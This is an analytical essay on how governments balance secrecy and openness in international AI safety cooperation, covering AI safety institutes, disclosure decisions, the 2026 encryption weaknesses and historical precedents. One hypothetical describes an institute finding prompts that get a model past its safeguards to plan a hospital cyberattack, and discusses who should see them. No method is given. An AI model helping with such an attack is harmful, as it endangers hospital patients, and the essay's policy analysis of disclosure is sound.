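# Secrecy and openness in international agreements on AI safety

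## What governments share about AI safety, and with whom

Governments use international agreements on AI safety to test AI models together, share what they learn about the risks, warn one another when a system goes wrong, or promise limits on what they and their companies build. Few of these agreements are treaties, and most are written understandings that create no obligation under international law.

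In each arrangement, governments have to decide who may know what. Much of the information is harmless, but some of it would help a competitor build a stronger model or show an attacker how to misuse one. Governments therefore keep part of it confidential, sharing it only within a defined group that has promised not to pass it on. The public may still know that the information exists.

### The AI safety institutes and their Network

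AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, do most of the technical work. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists their three functions as research, guidance for government and industry, and work with companies to test models before release. Structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves are called evaluations. CSIS compares the institutes to the US agency that crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. Unlike crash-test scores, however, some AI test results can be unsafe to publish, because a detailed account of how a model helped a tester plan a cyberattack may give readers instructions for carrying one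 out.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a group of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started work in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text but take part only through the EU (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). The United States was the first chair. The guest list for the founding meeting also included AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network, according to the *FACT SHEET* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency.

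In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. That does not explain why they removed "safety", a word the announcement uses only as part of the old name. MLex reported the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name in February 2025, according to BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*.

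The membership has stayed the same. The Network's recent publications are about method. Early in 2026 it issued a list of agreed practices for automated evaluations, which NIST announced for the American side in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network's first full best-practice guide followed in July. The guide covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping logs and making evaluations comparable. Members can publish this kind of advice without revealing what they found in a particular model.

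The founding promises went further than method, though with a good deal of hedging. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) names four areas of work:

- Research: members plan to share "the most relevant results, as appropriate".
- Testing: the work "may include" joint tests and the sharing of results from members' own evaluations, again "as appropriate".
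- Guidance: members plan common approaches to matters such as interpreting tests, "where appropriate".
- Inclusion: members plan to share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development, also "where appropriate".

The statement does not set a test for what is appropriate or name anyone to apply one, so in practice each member decides for itself. A member that shared no results from its own evaluations would not violate the statement.

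### Four forms of cooperation

A network is one of several forms of cooperation, and the form affects how much governments can share. In a bilateral partnership, two governments work together under a memorandum. The United States and the United Kingdom signed one for their institutes in April 2024, and the UK also has partnerships with Canada and France. Two governments that already exchange intelligence can share material with each other that neither would share with a group of ten. Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for evaluating national security risks might best stay among institutes with existing intelligence ties and secure facilities, while the whole Network works on the rest.

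Governments can share definitions and intentions with a very wide group through public summit declarations because these contain no secrets. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which set out a common understanding of AI safety at the British summit of November 2023.

Rival governments can also open a communication channel for one narrow purpose. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the United States and China had agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as a plan.

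Loose arrangements suit the current US administration. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

### "Super Intelligence" in American texts

The United States and China used different terms when they announced their channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as describing a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council as describing one for "AI incidents". The terms mean the same thing, since SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for artificial intelligence.

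Four days after that announcement, on 29 September 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the term as a replacement for the older one. The order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording until someone amends them.

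AI developers use "superintelligence", usually as one word, for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but an American text on "SI incidents" also covers ordinary chatbots. Usage also varies within the United States. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both SI and AI on the same State Department web page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". The federal order also asks for a proposed new legal definition of SI, so the two terms may not stay equivalent. Anyone drafting an agreement with the US government would do well to include a definition in the text.

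### Four kinds of information

People who argue over whether an agreement should be secret are often talking about different things. At least four things can be secret, and the reasons for secrecy differ for each.

The terms of the agreement are what the parties have promised each other and, in the extreme case, the fact that they have made any promises at all. Even public announcements can leave the terms unclear. For example, the White House wrote that the next exchange in the US–China talks would take place "by November 2026", while the State Council wrote "in November 2026". These are each government's account of the deal, and they may not match the wording the two sides agreed on.

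Evaluation results can range from a one-sentence statement that an institute tested a model and found no serious problem to a full record of every prompt and answer. Other material is much easier to share. Adan and colleagues consider it very low-risk to share how a country set up its institute, its standards for which models to test, and its evaluation software. They expected institutes to be more guarded about the architecture of the models they test and about elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do), because a rival could use either to build more powerful systems. Institutes have since become slightly more open about elicitation, and the Network's public guide of July 2026 includes recommendations on it.

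Incident data describe events in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside what its operator had authorised. They cover what happened, which system was involved, the cause, and whether anyone has fixed it. A warning is most useful in the first days after an incident, but that is also when the flaw is most likely to be unfixed. Agreeing on what counts as an incident is much easier than sharing the details of one, and Adan and colleagues list such definitions as low-risk.

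Evidence of compliance shows that a party is keeping its promises. A company that has promised to follow a published safety framework could provide internal records of the tests it ran, and a government that has accepted a limit on the size of models could provide data on how its computing centres have been used. Such evidence may reveal more than the promise did, since an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn what it is training.

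The Network's mission statement covers only part of this. It mentions research and evaluation results, and leaves out incidents and compliance entirely.

### The audiences

The other half of the problem is the question of whom a secret is kept from. Seven audiences matter:

- Partner governments are inside the agreement, but they do not start out equal. Some institutes have access to unreleased models, and the rest depend on what those institutes pass on.
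- Rival governments are those most likely to turn a shared finding to their own advantage. For the United States and its allies the main case is China, which remains outside the Network. Adan and colleagues proposed a halfway position in which individual Chinese scientists or university centres would join as associates or observers.
- Governments outside the agreement may be nobody's rival and still face the same risks. A model with a dangerous flaw is on sale in their countries too.
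- Legislatures pass laws and vote budgets. In 2024 several large AI companies asked the US Congress to give the American institute a basis in statute. A non-binding instrument usually needs no vote, so a parliament may hear of one only if ministers choose to mention it.
- AI companies form two audiences in practice, the developer of the model in question and its competitors.
- Researchers include the outside evaluators who test models without working for a government or a developer. The Network wrote its guide for them.
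- The public uses the systems and bears much of the risk. The UK government's case for the Network rests largely on public trust.

The last audience, the public, includes all the others. A government can tell a partner something without telling a rival, but rivals can read any report it publishes.

Suppose an institute finds a series of prompts that gets a model past its safeguards, so that it helps to plan an attack on a hospital's computers. The developer needs the exact prompts to repair the fault. A partner government whose hospitals use the model needs to know at once that the fault exists, and may want the prompts to test its own systems. A parliamentary committee needs to know only that the institute found something serious and how long the repair took. A rival government or a criminal could use the prompts to plan an attack. The institute would therefore share the prompts with the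 developer, perhaps with the partner, and with no one else. It has to decide how much of the finding to disclose to each party, rather than label the whole finding "secret" or "open".

Canada's institute has proposed a rule for what to make public in such cases. Its essay, which UK AISI describes as a case for maximum transparency, still allows "selective disclosure". Evaluators would publish an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold test sets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber dangers, along with what they learn about breaking through safeguards. This material could be misused, and a model may learn published test questions during training, after which the test no longer measures anything.

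### What the companies hold

AI developers hold most of what governments want to exchange, including the models, the details of how they were built and the records of what went wrong inside their companies. Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model for testing.

The American institute got its access through voluntary agreements. In 2024 its director, Elizabeth Kelly, spoke of "commitments from all of the leading frontier model developers" to work with it on tests, which the companies could presumably withdraw. The European Union has a stronger legal basis, because its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the largest models, and the EU's AI Office is responsible for drawing up codes of practice on how they assess and report serious risks. But the information still mostly comes from abroad, since almost all of these developers were American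 in 2024, according to CSIS.

By September 2026, several AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be open about their findings, the access they had and the terms they accepted. The signatories ask the companies to help make this openness possible but cannot compel them to do so.

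Company ownership also limits what one government can promise another. Adan and colleagues warn that a developer may be less willing to volunteer its models for testing if it knows that the institute testing them will share the results with its partners. An institute that promises to share more could therefore end up with fewer results to share.

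## How to decide whether a piece of information should be secret

Instead of promising to share everything or nothing, an institute can decide item by item. Five questions, asked in this order, will settle most cases:

1. What harm would release do? Count only what release adds. If attackers already know a trick, publishing it costs little.
2. What harm would withholding do? Someone may miss a warning, repeat a mistake or never see the evidence of a broken promise.
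3. Who needs the item in order to act? Repairing a system is one way to act, and so are voting on a budget and going to court.
4. Would a partial version serve them? A summary, a delayed copy or a bare warning may be enough.
5. When will the answer change? Most reasons for secrecy run out, so the decision should come with a date or an event that triggers a second look.

An official who stops after the first question will keep nearly everything secret, because almost any release could do some harm to somebody.

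The test works on individual pieces of information but badly on bundles of them. An evaluation report may contain the model's name, the kind of danger, the score, the test questions and the prompts that drew out the worst answers. If the prompts are dangerous, that is a reason to withhold them, but each of the other four items needs a separate decision.

### What release can do

Attackers gain most from details that save them work. An institute gives nothing away by repeating that users can sometimes talk a model out of its safeguards, because this is already well known. Publishing exact prompts that still work, however, would help attackers. Many cases fall between these two. For example, naming the general technique might save a skilled attacker a few weeks and do nothing for an unskilled one.

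Companies worry more about competitors. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) studies how international organisations handle secrets about war crimes, trade, nuclear weapons and foreign investment. Its commercial secrets include formulas and product designs, as well as ordinary business information such as customer lists, production costs and supply chains. An AI developer's equivalents include its training methods and the amount of computing power it uses for each project.

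Evidence of what another country is doing often reveals how it was obtained, so intelligence services fear that releasing it will expose their sources. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, as Carnegie and Carson recount, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders then knew that someone was watching, and went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. Publishing US intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 won President Kennedy support at home and showed that the Soviet Union had broken a pledge, but an internal CIA memo of March 1963 warned that the Soviets now knew exactly which mistakes to avoid.

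Releasing a test can make it useless, which is one reason Canada's institute would withhold some test sets. Once models have learned the questions, testers have to write new ones, and nobody can compare the new scores with the old.

Releasing information does not always cause these harms. A rival may lack the money or skill to use what it learns, or may already know it. A leak or a technical advance may soon expose the secret anyway, in which case Carnegie and Carson see little harm in revealing it. A government that objects to release on these grounds should therefore be able to say, at least in private, who would act differently as a result and how.

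### What withholding can do

Secret findings get fewer checks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, that the company's researchers had found with one of its AI models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could publish both.

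The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that outsiders could check the HAWK and AES results in very different ways. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can watch it recover keys. The AES result is a subtle speed-up. A machine-checked proof can help verify it only if the theorem states the right claim, and confirming that often takes human experts.

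Most findings about dangerous AI are probably closer to the AES result. When an institute reports that a model gave real help with a cyberattack, the finding depends on the institute's choices about prompts, scoring and what counts as help. If only a handful of people see the work, a mistake in any of these choices could go unnoticed for a long time.

Withholding information also leaves people at risk. A hospital in a country outside the agreement has no reason to switch off a faulty system that it believes is sound. Secrecy weakens enforcement too, since a government faces no consequences for breaking a promise if nobody else can see the breach.

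Secrecy also makes an institute harder to trust, because outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing or found something and kept quiet. The institute can partly solve this by publishing a plain result after every test, although a sudden silence would then be a clue that it had found something.

### Partial versions and expiry dates

Sharing only part of the information works better for a warning than for an accusation. A hospital told to install an update before Friday doesn't need proof if it trusts the sender, but a government asked to punish another government does, and the persuasive details are often the sensitive ones. Carnegie and Carson argue more generally that redacting the evidence for a claim removes much of the claim's value, because states and firms have reasons to lie.

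When to review a decision to keep information secret depends on the reason for secrecy. Secrecy about a flaw should usually end once users have installed the fix. Test questions can be published when the institute retires the test, and a trade secret loses value as the product ages. An intelligence source may need protection for decades. The harm from withholding information also changes over time, often faster than the need for secrecy, because a warning that arrives after an attack is of little use.

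### The test in numbers

Suppose an institute has found a flaw in a widely used model and has to decide whether to publish it. To show how the answers combine, this example uses invented numbers: a serious misuse of the flaw would cause 1,000 units of harm, and a failure to repair it would cause 100.

If publishing adds 1 percentage point to the chance of misuse, and withholding cuts the chance of repair by 30 percentage points, the institute should publish. The expected harm from publishing is 1% of 1,000, or 10, while the expected harm from withholding is 30% of 100, or 30.

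If the flaw is easier to exploit, so that publishing adds 5 percentage points to the chance of misuse, the expected harm from publishing is 50 and withholding is better. But the institute could also release a summary that leaves out the working details. If the summary adds half a point to the chance of misuse (an expected harm of 5) and lowers the chance of repair by 10 points (an expected harm of 10), its total expected harm is 15, less than that of either publishing or withholding.

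| Choice | Cost from misuse | Cost from lost repair | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a flaw that is hard to exploit | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Publish a flaw that is easy to exploit | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Withhold | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Publish a summary | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If the institute can only publish or withhold, it should withhold when publication adds more than 3 points of misuse risk. If it can also release a summary, it should do that instead of publishing in full once full publication adds more than 1.5 points. It should never withhold everything in this example, because that would be the better choice only if the summary itself added more than 2 points of risk. Officials who debate only whether to publish or withhold would therefore overlook the best option here whenever the flaw is at all easy to exploit.

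Comparing the expected harm of releasing information with that of withholding it requires an estimate of the misuse risk. Nobody knows that risk to within a percentage point, and a difference of a few points can reverse the result. The comparison also leaves out that release is permanent, whereas an institute that withholds information today can still publish it later. This favours waiting, but only when the institute expects to learn something relevant soon, because the harm from withholding builds up over time.

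The calculation also leaves out how a decision about one flaw affects later cases. A developer may not volunteer its next model after seeing its confidential material in print, and the public may not believe the next reassurance if it learns that a warning was buried. Finally, the official who decides will be blamed for a leak that helps an attacker, while the harm from secrecy falls on people who may never find out that a warning existed. This is likely to push officials towards too much secrecy, even when they calculate honestly.

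### When a promise of secrecy brings information out

The owner of a piece of information can release some version of it or tell no one. Carnegie and Carson argue for a third option, giving it in confidence to an international organisation.

They start from what they call the disclosure dilemma: a state or firm has information that would help cooperation but would harm its owner if widely released. Two things must be true at once. The owner must gain from informing others, for example because the information exposes a rival's cheating or clears the owner's own name. Wide release must also allow others to adapt in ways that hurt the owner, as the Serbian leaders did. If only the gain is present, the owner simply publishes. If only the harm is present, the owner has no reason to speak. When both are present, Carnegie and Carson find that states and firms typically keep quiet, and violations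 go unpunished. (The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman study a neighbouring problem, in which proof of a state's own compliance would expose it to its rivals.)

An organisation can ease the dilemma if it has what Carnegie and Carson call a confidentiality system, meaning rules and secure facilities that limit who sees what. The owner gives the sensitive details to the organisation's staff, who check them, and the organisation publishes only its conclusion. In an early draft of their theory, Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault, whereas earlier scholars had compared it to a conveyor belt carrying information to every member.

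The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is a clear case of confidentiality helping an international body obtain information. The United States had helped set up and fund the tribunal but refused to hand over intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. The lead prosecutor complained that indictments would be impossible without it. The tribunal then adopted procedures to protect such material, including more closed hearings. American officials began to share intelligence, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader.

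Almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information, according to Carnegie and Carson. The International Monetary Fund sorts its most sensitive banking documents into three tiers, and the secretariat of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, protects companies' technical data. These processes show that governments want confidentiality, but not whether it works.

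### How good the evidence is

To test whether protecting shared intelligence works, Carnegie and Carson combined statistical analysis of new data with interviews and archival research. For their nuclear study, they recorded when states gave intelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and also examined all the countries suspected of seeking a bomb. States shared more after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

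The direction fits the theory, but much else changed for the agency in the same years. The Cold War ended, and the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War led governments to give inspectors wider powers. Comparing the years before and after cannot fully separate the effect of better secrecy from the effects of these other changes. Any figure from nuclear inspections would also be a poor guide to AI, where private companies hold most of the evidence and can change a model within hours.

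Carnegie and Carson describe the same incentive in a trade dispute. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry in breach of trade rules. By their account, the Canadian government had a lot of information that could have helped to clear it, but withheld much of it and looked guiltier as a result. This is hard to explain as a simple attempt to hide guilt, because withholding the information hurt Canada. A single dispute is not enough to establish how often this happens.

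Most earlier scholars expected openness to help make governments keep their agreements. In their account, an international organisation collects reports from governments and others and publishes them widely. Members can then see who is cheating, the cheat's reputation suffers, and campaigners and voters put pressure on their own government. Robert Keohane, a leading figure in this tradition, wrote in 1984 that information should reach all members "more or less equally". The political appeal of openness is older. President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" at the end of the First World War.

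Carnegie and Carson accept this account for information that is not sensitive, so the disagreement is over how much of the decisive evidence is sensitive. In AI, a large share probably is, because the best evidence of what a company has trained, or of what went wrong inside it, is in the company's own records. But keeping that evidence confidential weakens public pressure, which is a strength of the older theory. Voters and campaigners can press a government only over things they know about, and a conclusion published without its evidence gives them little to work with.

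Reviewers received the book warmly. Published criticism tends to concern questions it leaves to others, and Claudia Hillebrand, in *Perspectives on Politics*, saw plenty of material in it for further work on the ethics of secrecy. Carnegie and Carson raise the most damaging objections themselves. States that supply intelligence can choose what to share, so they can direct scrutiny at their rivals and away from their friends. Confidential procedures also conflict with the aim of making international bodies answerable to the public. Finally, the arrangement depends on a reputation for keeping secrets, which takes years to build.

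An accused government also cannot rebut evidence it has never seen. If the intelligence is wrong, only the organisation's staff are in a position to notice. An AI body that took confidential evidence would therefore need secure storage and analysts good enough to doubt what a powerful member told them. Neither is among the four areas of work that the Network's founders set out.

### The encryption weaknesses of late 2026

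All five questions are hard to answer in a case from 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and said nothing in public for months.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private conversations between companies and the American government that began in the summer. At least three companies, including Google, said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American AI safety institute. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing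 power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

Until December this was a deep secret, meaning that outsiders did not know it existed. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not say which systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

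Three days later the two companies gave slightly more detail in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

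*Harm from release.* Publishing the methods would help anyone who had the resources to use them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, did not expect criminals to be able to do so and placed the threat in "the domain of national security". That leaves foreign intelligence services, which are few but very capable. Even the name of a weak algorithm would help them, because their mathematicians would then know where to look. The case for withholding the methods is therefore strong, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes it.

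Withholding the information does harm because users cannot judge which of their systems to fix first. Delay also does an unusual kind of harm here. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the NSA believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Upgrading does not protect messages that were already intercepted, so each month of silence before December may have added to the messages that someone will eventually read.

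Whether a piece of information should be secret depends partly on who needs to act and what they need to know to do so. The people who run computer systems need to know what to remove, what to install and by when, which they can do without seeing the attack. Independent cryptographers need to know more, because someone outside the two companies and the government should check that the replacements don't have the same weakness.

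The NSA provided a partial version of the information to the operators of America's most sensitive networks. Along with its warning, it published guidance telling them to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites. Because the guidance lists several methods, a reader can act on it and be safer without learning which of them, if any, the AI companies have broken.

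The public version was much less successful. Two days before the agencies' announcement, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack against certain lattice schemes, which belong to the same family as the methods meant to replace today's encryption. The NSA did not say whether its warning was related. Readers could easily conclude that the replacement was broken too, which would be a reason to delay the upgrade the NSA wanted. Whitehouse cleared this up on 3 December by telling journalists that the discovery concerned different algorithms, which were already in use. One sentence saying so on 2 December would have told an attacker almost nothing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

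In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026) attributes much of the confusion to the silence of experts who could have explained the news. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and wants NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, to speak for the government in place of the NSA. The second suggestion is a strong one, because the NSA breaks codes and so has its own reasons to keep a weakness quiet, which makes its reassurances carry less weight. The first is harder to carry out, because cryptographers could say little about the weakness without helping others find it. They could at least confirm that they had seen the evidence and found the official advice sound.

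The case for keeping the methods secret will weaken as users move to the new standards, because the methods will lose most of their value to an attacker, except for use on stored messages. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The British agency has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. In their joint statement, the companies set no date for publishing the methods or for reconsidering whether to publish them. They could have tied a review to an event, such as the completion of the most critical upgrades, without revealing anything.

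### Pausing research, and telling allies

The request to pause research goes beyond secrecy, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, treats it as a separate question. She thinks companies should be careful about how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, but that nobody should slow down discovery itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption because generations of researchers have tried openly to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. The two AI companies cite her argument in their joint statement, and they too have an interest in continuing the research.

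The best reply to Goldwasser is that a result can be stolen once someone has found it, and a pause delays that risk. Whether the pause helps depends on how soon rivals would reach the same result unaided. If they are only months behind, American researchers lose their early warning and gain very little safety. If they are many years behind, a theft could give them an attack long before the world has upgraded. Outsiders do not know how large the gap is, but a short one seems more likely given how quickly AI has been producing new mathematics in several countries, which favours Goldwasser.

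Her argument also applies to secrecy, where it is less favorable to the companies. If others will find the weaknesses anyway, secrecy only delays their discovery. That delay is useful only if the people at risk, many of whom live outside the United States, use it to upgrade.

Washington has told at least one ally about the discovery. Whitehouse said his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about the missing details to the NSA. Other allies seem to know less. *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az, relays a Politico report that EU countries worried they were not getting full information from Washington, and that European officials had to compare risks and calm the public without reliable facts.

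There are strong reasons to tell them. Their banks, hospitals and ministries rely on much the same encryption, and an adversary that reads a European ministry's messages will also read what American officials wrote to it. Without the facts, they have to guess how urgent the problem is from what better-informed organisations do, and that evidence is mixed. The AI companies have brought their deadlines forward by years, while the British agency has kept its own.

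One argument against telling allies which algorithm is weak is that each additional government adds people who might leak the secret, and the EU alone has 27 member states. Another is that an ally can use the information only by replacing the algorithm, and if it orders its agencies to do so in a hurry, everyone can work out why.

Both objections are much weaker if Washington shares only part of what it knows. It could give allied cyber agencies an assessment of how urgent the problem is and a list of methods to remove, with enough merely old ones included to hide which are weak. It could share the attack itself with only the few allied agencies that have the mathematicians to check it and the facilities to protect it. The other agencies can set sensible deadlines without seeing the attack, as long as they believe the agencies that have seen it.

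## Whether to publish the terms of an agreement

Governments can negotiate an agreement in private, withhold its text, publish the text but withhold an annex, or withhold the arrangements that officials later make to carry it out. Private negotiations are the easiest of these to defend, because the public can still judge the agreement once governments publish it.

### Secret talks

A negotiator has to reach a deal with the other side and also satisfy people at home. Suppose country B wants to inspect country A's largest data centres. A could accept up to 12 visits a year and B would settle for 8, so any number from 8 to 12 would suit both. A's negotiator is ready to offer 10, but voters in A don't know B's limit and can't tell whether that is a sensible offer or a sign of weakness. If they are watching, A's negotiator may insist on 6 to look tough. If B's negotiator demands 14 for the same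 reason, the talks can fail even though both governments would have accepted 10.

In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage modeled this problem mathematically. In the model, open bargaining helps voters hold their representatives to account, but it also gives representatives a reason to posture, which makes talks more likely to break down. Closed bargaining removes most of that reason, but voters learn less about whether their representatives served them well.

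*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* presents another model, in which some negotiators are better than others at working out what the other side wants, and the people they represent can't be sure which kind they have. When talks are public, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to pass for skilled. When talks are private, the people at home see only the final outcome. The model therefore supports private talks that lead to a public result, but not hiding the result. President Wilson came to much the same view. In 1918 he explained that his call for open covenants ruled out secret agreements but not private discussions of delicate matters.

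A private deal may harm people who had no part in negotiating it. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* examines disputes at the World Trade Organization, where the rules encourage governments to settle in private. It accepts that privacy makes a settlement more likely, but argues that it also lets the two sides strike deals that harm other countries. Agranov and Tergiman, in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, found something similar in an experiment. When their subjects had to compete for a share, they used private channels to win favours from whoever held power. Making all communication public reduced this competition and made the shares more equal.

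Laboratory volunteers differ from diplomats, and trade disputes are more about money than danger, but a similar risk could arise in AI. Two governments could agree on a testing standard that suits their own companies and leaves everyone else to adapt. They can reduce this risk while keeping the talks closed by announcing at the start who is negotiating and about what, and by publishing the text some weeks before it takes effect so that others have time to object.

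### A secret promise: the missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis probably offers the strongest argument for keeping an entire promise secret. On 27 October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to war over the nuclear missiles that the Soviets were installing in Cuba. That day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. In the evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months, provided Moscow kept this secret. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The only American concession made public was a pledge not to invade the island.

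President Kennedy had a respectable reason for secrecy. Turkey was a NATO ally that did not want to be part of a trade, and other allies might have concluded that Washington would bargain away their defences under threat. A less respectable reason was that congressional elections were ten days away.

The arrangement could work in secret because Kennedy had promised a single action, due within months, and the Soviet Union could see for itself whether the missiles had gone. They were gone by the end of April 1963. Congress did not have to pass a law, and no company had to change what it did.

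The promise's effect is less certain. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in the Soviet archives, concluded that Khrushchev had decided to back down before his ambassador's report arrived. Kennedy could not have known that, and the offer was reasonable given what he did know.

The later harm is easier to see. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Congress early in 1963 that there had been no deal. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir of the crisis left out the explicit promise, and its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted this only in 1989. The need to reassure Turkey may have justified silence for a few years, but hardly for 26. During that time many Americans believed that President Kennedy had won by firmness alone, which was a poor lesson for later presidents to draw.

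Few promises about AI would suit this kind of secrecy. If a government secretly promised that one of its companies would not train a certain model, the other side could not confirm it with aerial photographs. The company would have to know about the promise, and so would any inspectors. The promise might also have to last for years, and each new official who learned of it could leak it.

### Secret annexes and working arrangements

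Governments more often publish an agreement's main text and withhold the details than keep the whole agreement secret. The details can be in an annex, which comes with the main text and might list the sites that inspectors may visit. They can also be in an implementing arrangement, which sets out how officials will do the work and which those officials may write months later. Governments have good reason to withhold some of these details, such as the location of a secure server or the dates of surprise visits.

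If the published text mentions that an annex has been withheld, the annex is a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders know something is missing and can ask about it. Otherwise, readers believe they have seen the whole agreement. In the public text of their 1939 pact, for example, Germany and the Soviet Union promised not to attack each other, while a secret protocol divided eastern Europe between them. The Soviet Union denied for decades that the protocol existed.

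Keeping part of an agreement secret can do damage even when people know the secret exists, if they need the hidden part to judge the rest. In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme. On the same day Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency signed a "road-map" for settling questions about Iran's past work related to nuclear weapons. The agency published the road-map, which mentioned two separate arrangements, but kept those arrangements confidential. One dealt with Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected Iran had carried out explosives tests relevant to a bomb.

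Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, said he had a legal duty to keep the arrangements confidential, as the agency does with similar documents for other countries. He repeated this to American senators that August. Confidentiality matters because governments would be slower to let inspectors in if the agency lost its reputation for discretion.

Members of Congress were not satisfied. They had passed a law in May that gave them time to review any nuclear agreement with Iran, including side agreements. Obama administration officials said that the agency had briefed them on the arrangements but that they had no copies. Republicans called the arrangements "secret side deals". In August the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the Parchin document, which appeared to let Iranians collect the samples at their own site. Amano denied that he had handed inspections over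 to Iran, but he couldn't release the text to prove it. In September the House of Representatives voted 245 to 186 that the president had not submitted everything the law required.

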